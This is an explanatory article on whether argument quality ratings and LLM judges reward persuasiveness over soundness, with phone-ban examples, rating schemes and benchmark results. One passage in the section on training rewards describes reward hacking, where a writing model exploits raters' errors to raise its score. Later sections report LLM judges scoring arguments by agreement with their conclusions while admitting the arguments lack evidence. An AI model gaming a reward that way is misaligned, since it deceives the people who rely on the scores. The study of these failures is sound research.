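# Whether argument quality scores reward persuasiveness over soundness

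## What argument quality scores measure, and how soundness differs from persuasiveness

An argument quality score is a rating, ranking or predicted preference that expresses how good an argument is. It may come from people, from a model trained to predict people's judgments, or from a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Researchers in computational argumentation, the part of language technology that deals with arguments, built such scores for argument search engines, tools that help students write, and systems that debate. The scores can also serve as training signals for language models that write arguments.

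People may call an argument good because it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion, or because it is persuasive. An argument is often both, because true and relevant reasons can persuade people. Aristotle counted reasoning as one of three means of persuasion, along with the speaker's credibility and the audience's emotions. Whether a score measures soundness or persuasiveness matters mainly when an argument has one without the other.

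### Validity, soundness and cogency

In logic, an argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. "All birds can swim, and sparrows are birds, so sparrows can swim" is valid, although its first premise is false. A sound argument, in the strict sense, is valid and has true premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the example that all humans are living beings and all living beings are mortal, so all humans are mortal.

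Few arguments about policy, medicine or daily life meet this standard, and few people who make them intend to. Someone who cites a trial in support of a school rule means that the rule will probably work, not that it cannot fail. In a good argument of this kind, the conclusion is true in a large share of the possible situations where the premises are true, but not in all of them. Philosophers call these arguments defeasible, because new information can undo them. A valid deduction stays valid whatever premise one adds, but learning that the schools in the trial also hired extra teachers weakens the case for the rule. Most arguments in natural language are defeasible, according to *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveys theories of argument quality and proposes a rating scheme.

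The strict test would therefore fail nearly every everyday argument, careful or careless, and a score needs to distinguish the two. So an argument counts as sound here if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the arguer claims. A conclusion presented as probable needs less support than one presented as certain. Some philosophers instead keep deductive validity as the main criterion of a correct argument. They can make the school example valid by adding a premise, such as "what worked in those schools will work in this one", which moves all the doubt into that premise. The choice makes little difference for scoring, since somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

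Cogency is the closest criterion to soundness in the usual rating schemes. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. These three criteria go back to *Logical Self-Defense*, a 1977 textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair later conceded that each had drawn criticism but argued that they still had a place, though "in much-modified roles".

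Theorists use "acceptable" instead of "true" as the standard for premises because the truth of a premise is often unclear, but "acceptable" is a weaker standard. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the guideline for expert raters, which counts a premise as acceptable if the rater thinks it true or can "see no reason for not believing that it may be true". A plausible falsehood passes that test, so a careful rater can judge an unsound argument to be cogent.

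### Two arguments for a phone ban

An invented pair of arguments illustrates the difference. Suppose a town has to decide whether its secondary school should ban phones. In a trial of twelve schools similar to the town's own, the organisers drew lots to decide which six would ban phones for a year. Marks rose more in every school with the ban than in any school without it. Separately, a school called Northfield chose to ban phones, and its marks rose steeply the year after, but nobody compared it with schools that still allowed phones.

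> **Argument A.** Twelve schools like ours drew lots to decide which six would ban phones for a year. Marks rose more in the schools with the ban, so a ban would probably raise marks here.

> **Argument B.** The year after Northfield banned phones, its marks soared. That is what happens when we give children their attention back, and no parent who cares could oppose it.

Argument A is plain and sound. The schools were assigned by lot, so ambitious schools that would have improved anyway could not have chosen the ban. Chance is also a poor explanation, because if the ban did nothing, only one of the 924 ways to pick six schools out of twelve would have put the six biggest improvers in the group with the ban. The conclusion is qualified with "probably".

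Argument B also starts from a true premise, but its causal claim rests only on one event having followed another. Logicians call this error *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), and Lander University's *False Cause*, a page for logic students, lists it among the standard fallacies. Northfield's marks might have risen because the exam was easier or because that year's pupils were stronger. The argument then uses marks at one school to draw a conclusion about the character of any parent who disagrees.

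A fallacy is a recognisable pattern of faulty reasoning. Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, records the philosopher Douglas Walton's definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be correct but is not. If Walton is right, a bad inference that fooled nobody would not be a fallacy, so every fallacy involves some gap between soundness and appearance.

Arguments A and B recommend the same policy, which is probably a good one on the stipulated facts, but B is still unsound. Soundness is a property of the reasons, so checking whether the recommendation is right isn't enough to score it.

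Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves an audience towards its conclusion, so it varies with the audience. B might persuade parents but not a school statistician. Researchers can measure persuasiveness directly by recording people's opinions before and after they read the argument. Most quality scores instead rely on judgments of how convincing or usable the argument is, which are easier to collect.

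### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

In 1969 the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca asked whether a "strong" argument is one that does gain an audience's assent or one that ought to. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote them to show how unclear the word remains, and their own scheme drops it. They divide the quality of an argument into three main dimensions:

- **Cogency** is the logical dimension, with the three criteria of acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises.
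- **Effectiveness** is the rhetorical one. Argumentation is effective if it persuades the target audience of the author's stance or strengthens their agreement with it. Its parts are credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement.
- **Reasonableness** concerns the wider discussion. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way that the audience can accept, which includes an adequate reply to the objections one can foresee.

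In the phone ban example, a rater using the scheme can give Argument A high marks for cogency and modest ones for emotional appeal, and lower its reasonableness score because it ignores, for example, the parent who wants to reach a child in an emergency. Argument B can earn high marks for clarity and emotional appeal but a low one for the sufficiency of its single premise. Three experts used the scheme to rate 320 arguments from online debate sites, scoring every dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated strongly, so the ratings separate the two less cleanly than the definitions do. The effectiveness scores were also the experts' estimates, and the study did not measure whether any reader changed their mind.

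### How people and models produce the scores

The simplest procedure is to show people one argument at a time and ask whether it is good. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) at IBM did this for 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, with ten annotators for each argument. Annotators answered yes or no to whether they would "recommend a friend to use that argument *as is* in a speech" for or against the topic, whatever their own opinion. The wording came from an earlier IBM paper, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), which used the share of yes answers as the score.

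Gretz and colleagues instead weighted each annotator by reliability and divided the total weight of those who said yes by the total weight of all who answered. If ten equally reliable annotators answer and seven say yes, the score is 0.7. They measured reliability by agreement with other annotators, so someone who regularly marked down fluent fallacies that the others liked would count for less.

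The question about a friend's speech concerns how useful an argument is to a speaker. People answering it may well consider whether the argument would survive a rebuttal, which brings in soundness to some extent, but the task doesn't require them to check any premise. Toledo and colleagues said they had a persuasive speech in mind and expected the scores to favour efficient phrasing and penalise typos. One argument for subsidising student loans, "for reach excelent education", scored 0.05.

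To see what separated high scores from low ones, Gretz and colleagues also had experts rate 100 arguments on ten dimensions from Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme, including cogency. The largest differences between the top and bottom fifths of the corpus were in global relevance, which is whether an argument helps to settle the issue (0.72 on a three-point scale), and in effectiveness (0.64). Cogency also rose with the score, but by less. This is weak evidence that the score follows persuasiveness more closely than logic, because the sample was small.

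Judging one argument in isolation is hard, and annotators disagree. Their average agreement on the IBM question was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers therefore show annotators two arguments side by side. *Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) used this method to build the UKP convincingness corpus, which has 16,927 pairs of arguments from debate websites. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same debate, and five crowd workers judged which was more convincing, with ties allowed. These labels measure persuasiveness, and Wachsmuth and colleagues likewise class them as a measure of rhetorical effectiveness.

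Habernal and Gurevych also instructed workers not to judge the truth of the proposition, probably so that they would be fair to positions they reject. Still, in one pair about compulsory physical education, four of the five workers preferred an argument that blamed 112,000 deaths in a single year on lack of exercise, and one explained that it "uses statistics". Workers did not have to check the figure. The reasons they gave do include things a logician would approve of, such as facts, cited sources and coherent explanation. But workers were rewarding the appearance of support, which sound arguments usually have and unsound ones can imitate.

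Choices between pairs have to become numbers before one can rank a whole collection. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each argument *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)).

Only the difference between two scores matters, and one finds the scores that best reproduce the observed choices. With invented votes on the phone-ban pair, and a third argument C:

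- 75 of 100 people prefer B to A, so *s*_B − *s*_A = ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10.
- People prefer A to C by two to one, so *s*_A − *s*_C = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the model predicts that B beats C six times in seven.

The method assumes that all arguments lie on a single line from worse to better. Toledo and colleagues found support for something close to this in their own pairs. Preferences were consistent (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z) in 96.2% of 892 sets of three arguments. But a consistent scale can still measure persuasiveness rather than soundness, because the calculation doesn't show why 75 people chose B. Habernal and Gurevych used a different method, PageRank, which was Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. They drew an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, so the arguments with the highest PageRank scores were ranked least convincing.

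Because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, researchers train models to predict them. Gretz and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to score an argument on a given topic. They trained it on 49 topics and tested it on 15 others, where its predictions correlated with the crowd's scores at 0.52 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Such a model is trained to match the crowd's judgments, so if the crowd prefers Argument B, scoring A higher counts as an error.

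A language model can judge arguments without training on votes. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave each model the issue, the stance, the argument and a definition of one quality dimension from the scheme of Wachsmuth and colleagues, then asked it to choose high, medium, low or "cannot judge". They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, models from 2023 that newer ones have surpassed, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. Researchers can ask such a judge for cogency by name, but in this study the score depended on the wording of the request as well as on the argument. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings with the experts' definitions and more high ones with definitions simplified for students, so asking for cogency does not guarantee that the score reflects only cogency.

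### From score to reward

A score becomes a training reward when developers use it to change the model that writes the arguments. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many arguments for, say, the phone ban, a scorer grades each one, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write arguments like the high-scoring ones. This takes far more grades than people can supply, so developers usually train a reward model on a limited set of human choices. They often use the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting the reward model until the difference between its scores for two texts predicts which one people preferred. The writing model then learns to produce whatever made people choose one text over another, including anything they favored in error. Exploiting such errors to raise the score is known as reward hacking. Gretz and colleagues gave people a similar incentive on a small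 scale by promising contributors extra payment for arguments that the annotators would rate highly.

### Three claims about the scores

The worry that argument quality scores reward persuasiveness over soundness contains three separate claims:

1. Scores respond to features that have nothing to do with soundness, such as length or a confident tone.
2. Unsound arguments outscore sound ones.
3. Training on the scores widens the gap, so that a model's scores rise while the soundness of its arguments stays put or falls.

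A scorer can reward polish and still rank sound arguments above unsound ones. Suppose that soundness and polish each run from 0 to 1, that Argument A has soundness 1 and polish 0.2, and that Argument B has soundness 0 and polish 1. If a scorer computes 0.5 × soundness + 0.2 × polish, A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.20. If the two weights are swapped, A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.50. An experiment that rewrites one argument in smoother prose and finds a higher score therefore shows only that polish has some weight. To learn whether unsound arguments win, an experiment has to compare sound and unsound arguments directly.

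A scorer's behaviour on existing arguments doesn't settle what training on it will do, because that depends on which improvements are easiest for the model to make. Under the first set of weights, soundness raises the score the most, so training rewards a model for using good evidence when it can find it. But a model can also write Argument A word for word about a town where no such trial took place. The argument would be unsound because its premises would be false, yet a scorer given only the text would still score it 0.54.

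## How people rate fallacious arguments

Most argument quality scores start from human judgments, so it matters how people rate faulty reasoning. Some researchers have asked raters to score logic and persuasiveness separately, to see whether the scores differ. Others have compared ratings of arguments with known flaws to ratings of better arguments.

### Separate scores for logic and persuasion

Three experts rated arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. An expert who found an argument logical usually also expected it to persuade. Scores for overall quality correlated at 0.84 with cogency and 0.81 with effectiveness.

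Logic and persuasiveness may go together in these arguments, as the theory behind the rating scheme predicts. The finer scores fit this, since effectiveness correlated at 0.73 with whether the premises were sufficient but at only 0.31 with emotional appeal. The emotional figure may be too low, because most of the arguments made little use of emotion and got the middle score for it. The texts also came from debate websites, and about half of them got the lowest score for cogency. A post that gives hardly any reasons is likely to be both illogical and unpersuasive.

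The experts may instead have formed one general impression of each argument and recorded it twice. The 0.81 figure compares each expert's cogency scores with the same expert's effectiveness scores. Different experts agreed much less when scoring the same dimension, and even the pair who agreed most reached only 0.44 on cogency and 0.45 on effectiveness. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if each expert's overall liking for an argument drove both scores.

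Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, met the same difficulty when they built a larger corpus of 5,285 texts. Their four expert raters, all with advanced degrees in linguistics, had trouble telling the scheme's 15 aspects apart, so the researchers kept only the three main dimensions and overall quality. Experts still sometimes score the dimensions differently. One pilot text, probably ironic, defended censorship by arguing that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone believed the leader. Two experts gave it 4 out of 5 for cogency, but one gave it 1 for effectiveness and the other gave it 5.

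Crowd workers and experts agreed moderately on posts from a question-and-answer site (0.42 for cogency, 0.52 for effectiveness). Agreement fell to 0.14 for cogency and 0.11 for effectiveness on posts from debate forums, which look more like the arguments in most quality corpora. A crowd's cogency score for a debate-forum post therefore poorly predicts how an expert would rate its logic.

A high correlation between cogency and effectiveness would not rule out a problem with fallacies. Suppose a corpus has 100 arguments, of which 50 are low on both, 40 are high on both, and 10 are polished fallacies with low cogency and high effectiveness. The correlation is still 0.82, even though every polished fallacy persuades. To find out how people treat fallacies, researchers have to write them or select them deliberately.

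### Agreement with the conclusion

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, wrote arguments for and against eight disputed claims in American politics, such as whether abortion should be legal. They analysed the answers of 152 people in the United States. Participants first said how far they believed each claim, on a seven-point scale, and then rated the quality of one argument about it on a six-point scale. All arguments were 75 words long and came in three versions:

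- Good arguments gave strong evidence of the kind that already features in public debate.
- Inconsistent arguments put a strong reason against the conclusion between two reasons for it.
- Authority arguments relied mainly on the fact that a politician, celebrity or organisation had endorsed the conclusion.

People rated the good arguments highest, 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones, which scored 0.66 points above the appeals to authority. The researchers were surprised that inconsistency lowered scores less than a weak appeal to authority, and they suggest that readers overlooked the contradiction because the individual reasons were strong. But readers could also take the contradictory reason in the middle as an honest concession, and a celebrity's bare endorsement gives them little to evaluate. So the higher scores for inconsistent arguments are not clear evidence that raters reasoned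 badly.

Agreement with the conclusion had a larger effect. Each extra step of belief in a claim raised the rating of arguments for it by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of arguments against it by 0.35. From one end of the belief scale to the other, ratings changed by about 1.95 points, compared with 1.45 points between a good argument and an appeal to authority. This somewhat overstates the effect of belief, because it compares people at opposite extremes.

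The same estimates roughly indicate when people rate a fallacy above a good argument, assuming that someone neutral about a claim would rate arguments for and against it alike. A person one step above neutral should rate a good argument against the claim about 0.8 points higher than an appeal to authority for it. Two steps above neutral, that lead shrinks to 0.15 points, and at the top of the scale the appeal to authority scores half a point higher. An inconsistent argument for one's own side scores better still, and outscores a good argument for the other side at two steps. Fallacies therefore outscore good arguments mostly among people with firm opinions.

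People gave higher scores to arguments for their own side, whether the arguments were good or bad. They still scored the good ones higher than the bad ones, and quality affected their scores about as much as it affected the scores of people who didn't agree.

In an earlier experiment by Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, the effect of belief was about 2.5 times that of argument quality. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a ratio of about three for the first of three experiments that the pair later published in the journal *Cognition*. These ratios depend on how good and how bad the researchers made the arguments, so neither is a general measure of how much belief matters relative to evidence. The third experiment was a cleaner test because its inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions presented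 the same evidence, using essentially the same sentences in a different order. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

*Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes a similar pattern for poorly justified arguments about cannabis, genetically modified organisms, euthanasia, immigration and nuclear power. In nine of ten sets of fallacies, participants' attitudes to the topic predicted their ratings better than their cognitive characteristics did. Cognitive characteristics mattered most when participants had to reject a bad argument for a view they held.

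Letting belief affect a rating can be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false also has grounds to suspect the premises. But it makes the average quality score depend on who is on the panel. If most raters favour phone bans, a fallacy in favour of a ban will score higher than an equally bad fallacy against one.

### The named author of a text

A rater's opinion of the author can also change judgments of logic. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States each rated 32 comments on news stories for logical accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the 32 comments contained one of eight common fallacies. The researchers chose fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and culture, so political loyalty should have mattered less than in the experiments on abortion and gun control.

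Participants saw the same comments under different labels. The researchers told some that a human had written them, others that an AI had, and others that a human and an AI had worked together, with either the human or the AI leading. A control group saw no label. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI. The researchers also gave the comments and labels to three language models, which newer models have since surpassed.

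| Rater and label | Comments with a fallacy | Comments without |
|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 (all groups together) |
| People, "AI" | 2.53 | |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | 2.59 | |
| People, "human" | 3.35 | |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.37 | |
| GPT-5.2, all labels | 2.68 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all labels | 2.35 | 3.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all labels | 2.19 | 2.85 |

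Without a label, people rated fallacious comments about 1.4 points below the others. When they thought a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, the gap shrank to about half a point. The label made almost no difference to ratings of comments without a fallacy, so it mainly made people more lenient toward bad reasoning. Participants who saw one of the two trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests they checked the reasoning less closely. They were no less confident in their ratings than participants who saw the other labels.

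The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, so they were more consistent than people's. But the models were not better at spotting fallacies in every respect. People who saw no label separated the two groups of comments by more than any model did. Gemini 2.5 Flash separated them by 1.24 points, and the other two models by about 0.7.

People and models also missed different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, and to false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. They gave low ratings to slippery slopes, in which one small step supposedly leads to disaster, and to appeals to the majority. The models were most lenient towards arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional.

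These figures probably overstate how well people judge fallacious arguments in ordinary reading. The participants had just read a short introduction to fallacies, and the question directed them to logic. Raters who choose the more convincing of two arguments get no such warning. But even experts disagree about which comments in this collection contain a fallacy, so some of the high ratings may reflect doubtful labels rather than poor judgment.

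### Evidence that good argument is rewarded

People do better when they judge a single move in a discussion than when they judge a whole argument for a cause. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009), by the argumentation scholars Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels, reports a long series of experiments with people who had no training in argumentation theory. Participants read short exchanges and rated how reasonable a speaker's contribution was. They judged many fallacies unreasonable and rated legitimate moves higher, but they were stricter about some fallacies than others. For instance, they strongly disapproved of direct insults and were more tolerant of the reply that an opponent doesn't practise what he preaches.

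This is good evidence that ordinary people have a sense of fair argument, and it suggests that fallacies scored low in the other experiments not just because people had been taught their names. It does not measure persuasion, because someone can call a personal attack unreasonable and still trust its target less afterwards.

In several reviews, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments that compared messages differing in one respect. He found that arguing in ways a critic would approve of mostly doesn't make a message less persuasive. Messages that state their conclusion openly, spell out their supporting reasons and identify their sources tend to persuade at least as well as vaguer ones. Messages that raise objections and answer them tend to do better than messages that ignore them. The exception is a message that mentions objections without answering them, which tends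 to do slightly worse than a one-sided message even though it is more candid.

O'Keefe's reviews count against the idea that persuasion generally requires bad argument. But most of the practices he reviewed concern how openly someone argues, and people can also use them when making unsound arguments. The writer of Argument B could name Northfield's head teacher as a source, state the conclusion plainly and answer the parent who worries about emergencies. The argument would become more persuasive, and in some ways better, but its causal claim would still rest on one school's results.

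Many other experiments seem to show that strong arguments persuade better than weak ones, at least when people think carefully about them. O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected in 1995 that much of this research is circular. Experimenters often wrote a large set of arguments, recorded the thoughts each one prompted in a test group, and called an argument "strong" if those thoughts were mostly favourable and "weak" if they were mostly unfavourable. When the strong arguments persuaded more people in the main experiment, the result followed almost directly from how the experimenters had chosen them. If parents in the test group had liked Argument B, it would have counted as strong.

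To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to decide which arguments are good without consulting an audience. Nahar and colleagues used comments that experts had checked for fallacies. Deans-Browne and colleagues defined good and bad arguments by the evidence in them. In the *Cognition* experiments, according to Hedrih, the researchers first had 49 people confirm that the good arguments seemed better side by side. This partly brings back the circularity and makes it less impressive that later participants preferred those arguments too. Automatic scoring can have the same problem. If developers train a scorer on votes and test it on more votes, a high result shows that it predicts votes, but it may still be poor at judging reasons.

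### Average ratings and particular fallacies

On average, people rated better-reasoned arguments above fallacious ones in every experiment that compared the two. Readers also found fallacy-free arguments more convincing in a study of emotional framing, which a later section describes. The evidence is against the claim that people generally prefer fallacies.

However, people often use scores to choose between two particular arguments, and an average can mislead them. Suppose that Nahar and colleagues' ratings of each kind of comment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a figure chosen only for illustration. Without a label, a randomly chosen fallacious comment would then outscore a randomly chosen sound one about 15% of the time. With the "human" label, it would do so about 36% of the time, although the sound comments would still have the higher average.

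Raters probably miss some kinds of fallacy more often than others. The weak steps in a slippery slope argument are stated in the text, where a reader can see them. The flaw in a hasty generalisation is usually something the text leaves out, such as how many cases the arguer looked at. "Four out of five dentists recommend this toothpaste" sounds like evidence until one asks how many dentists there were. Argument B generalises from a single school, in addition to confusing sequence with cause. Adding raters won't help much with such an argument. A larger panel evens out individual quirks, but if most of its members forget to ask about other schools, the argument gets a high score and the raters agree closely about it.

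## How language model judges rate fallacious arguments

To penalize a fallacy, a language model judge has to detect it and lower the score because of it. Researchers test the first ability by asking a model to name the fallacy in a text, and the second by comparing the scores it gives to good and bad arguments. A model can have one ability without the other. It may rate a slippery slope argument low without being able to name the fallacy, or explain what an argument lacks and still give it six out of seven. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this problem "fallacy-oversight bias" in its list of the ways model judges go wrong.

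### Recognising faulty reasoning

Language models are mediocre at naming fallacies. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 tasks about arguments, giving them a definition of each task. When asked to sort faulty arguments into 13 types, Mistral-22b, Llama-3.3-70b and Qwen3-32b scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many fallacies of each type a model finds with how many of its labels are right. When asked to find fallacies in election debates, they scored between 0.03 and 0.13, partly because a model earned credit only if the passage it picked exactly matched the annotators' passage. Newer models have also surpassed all three.

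A judge can mark down a fallacious argument without being able to name the fallacy. The three models in the study by Nahar and colleagues gave fallacious comments clearly lower scores, although the question directed them to the logic and the comments were short.

Models do worse when they have to analyze the arguments in a whole debate. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators recorded whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, whether they made the conclusion more likely, and whether the speaker had answered the other side. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 then answered the same questions. The annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.86, corrected for chance), but no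 model's average agreement with them exceeded 0.3, though GPT-4o reached 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. The models often reported that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some.

The models' choice of winner also often did not match their own scores. Human annotators gave the speaker they named as winner the higher total for argument strength 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so less than 40% of the time. The models also favoured the second speaker, which was the AI in the debates against people. They named the second speaker the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators.

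Yet the debating models were persuasive. De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio and played them to 15 listeners. Those who didn't know an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 35% for those who knew or suspected it. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue convincingly without understanding the argument. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they deliberately used different models as debaters and judges, so no single model both persuaded the listeners and failed the questions. Each judge also had to pick the arguments out of the transcript before scoring them, and some of the disagreement may come from that step.

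### Agreement with the conclusion

Some judges give high scores to arguments they have identified as weak. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, which include opinions, misinformation and harmful statements. The arguments for and against each claim have matching structures, so a judge that considers only how well each side argues should score them similarly. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

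A model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot", the score rose to 6, and the model praised the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although it contained no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences 1. In general, bare assertions that agreed with a model's training could score 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

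The average effect is smaller than these examples suggest. For harmful claims, the gap between a bare claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with GPT-4o-mini at 1.57. The gap had the same direction for every model. The largest average gap, about 3.4 points, was for misinformation. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, and the gap remained with all of them. Explicit instructions to ignore agreement widened it in 35–43% of conditions.

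Zahraei and colleagues also examined the reasons that eight models wrote when they gave a bare assertion 5 or more:

- In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies or institutions that the text never mentioned.
- In 11%, it referred vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus, which the text also never mentioned.
- In 88%, it admitted that the argument had no evidence and scored it highly all the same.

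A model gave a score of 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act" and wrote that "although it lacks supporting evidence or elaboration, its straightforwardness makes it persuasive". A model's written reasons may not be what produced its score, but most of these judges had the information they needed to give a low score.

The judges' scores might have reflected whether the claims were true. For example, a judge could reasonably expect most readers to accept a sentence saying that bleach does not cure COVID-19. To test this, the researchers gave a small model, OLMo-3 7B, extra training on 1,002 documents praising a fictional Dr Soriel Anvik. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. Because there is no truth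 about an invented person, the documents must have caused the change. The two scores quoted are extreme examples, since the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

The same thing happened when the models rated quality instead of persuasiveness. GPT-4o-mini scored well-written essays defending a harmful claim 2.76 points lower than essays with the same structure defending the opposite claim. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.24. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, GPT-4o-mini scored the one on the true side about two points higher. Asking for explicit reasoning doesn't reliably help either, since it widened OLMo-3's gap in the debate task from 0.36 to 2.86.

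A quality score can therefore measure the judge's agreement with the conclusion, as well as soundness and persuasiveness. A judge biased towards phone bans in schools may give high scores to Argument A, with its twelve schools, to Argument B, with its single school, and to the bare sentence "Schools should ban phones". A judge biased against bans may give all three low scores. These scores don't measure soundness well, because soundness depends on the reasons given, and the bare sentence gives none. They don't measure persuasiveness either, because a reader who already holds a view has little room to move towards it.

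A well-informed judge that scores arguments by whether it agrees with their conclusions can seem to be scoring soundness, because its opinions are mostly right and sound arguments usually have true conclusions. The difference shows up when a bad argument has a true conclusion, as in Argument B, or when a careful argument has a conclusion that the judge wrongly rejects. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a related failure in a simpler task, where judges compare an answer with a supplied reference answer. The judges' prior knowledge interferes with the comparison, and common changes to the instructions don't fix it.

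### Fallacies that change a model's answer

A fallacy can also lead a judge to accept a false conclusion, and a score that follows the judge's agreement will then reward the fallacy. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measured how often models change their answers in this way. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions, each with a single answer that can be checked. Each question comes with a false claim and, in nearly every case, ten arguments for that claim, one for each of ten fallacies, which makes 19,492 arguments in all. For the question of which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, the answer is oxygen and the false claim is silicon. A hasty generalisation in support of silicon might point out that sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

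Ten language-model writers, each assigned a different fallacy, wrote the arguments by combining true facts that a program retrieved from Wikipedia with plausible false claims generated by DeepSeek-R1. Another model sent back any argument that did not contain the intended fallacy. Its decisions matched those of five experts more than 95% of the time.

The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the question, and continue only if the model answers correctly.
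2. They state the false claim without any argument, and stop if the model accepts it.
3. They present up to three fallacious arguments, asking the question again after each one, and stop if the model switches to the wrong answer.

The first two steps remove questions that the model couldn't answer and claims that it would have believed anyway. The measure, LFR@*k* (for "logical fallacy resistance"), uses the questions that remain:

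LFR@*k* = (questions on which the model has not given a wrong answer after *k* arguments) / (questions that passed steps 1 and 2).

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then accepts the false claim on 10 of those when it is stated without an argument. If the model still avoids the wrong answer on 49 of the remaining 70 after three arguments, its LFR@3 is 49/70, or 70%. An answer that expresses uncertainty counts as resistance, so a high score can include questions on which the fallacy made the model less certain.

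The table gives LFR@3 as a percentage, averaged over four sets of questions. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if it had only one, and a straw man is a distorted version of the opposing view.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 26 | 44 | 59 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 20 | 45 | 72 | 83 |
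| Llama-3.1-405B | 77 | 29 | 57 | 80 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 56 | 59 | 40 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 93 |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall, but the largest still failed to resist equivocation about 70% of the time. The GPT models were weakest against appeals to authority, and GPT-4 resisted only 39% of them on one set of questions. The published figures for GPT-4 appear to contain a copying error, so its averages are approximate. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2.

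Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist flawed reasoning better than distraction and distortion, but the evidence for that grouping is weak. Much of the difference comes from equivocation and straw man, whereas models mostly resisted personal attacks, which are in the same distraction and distortion group. The paper is also inconsistent about which group appeal to authority belongs to. The scores for individual fallacies are more informative than the comparison between groups.

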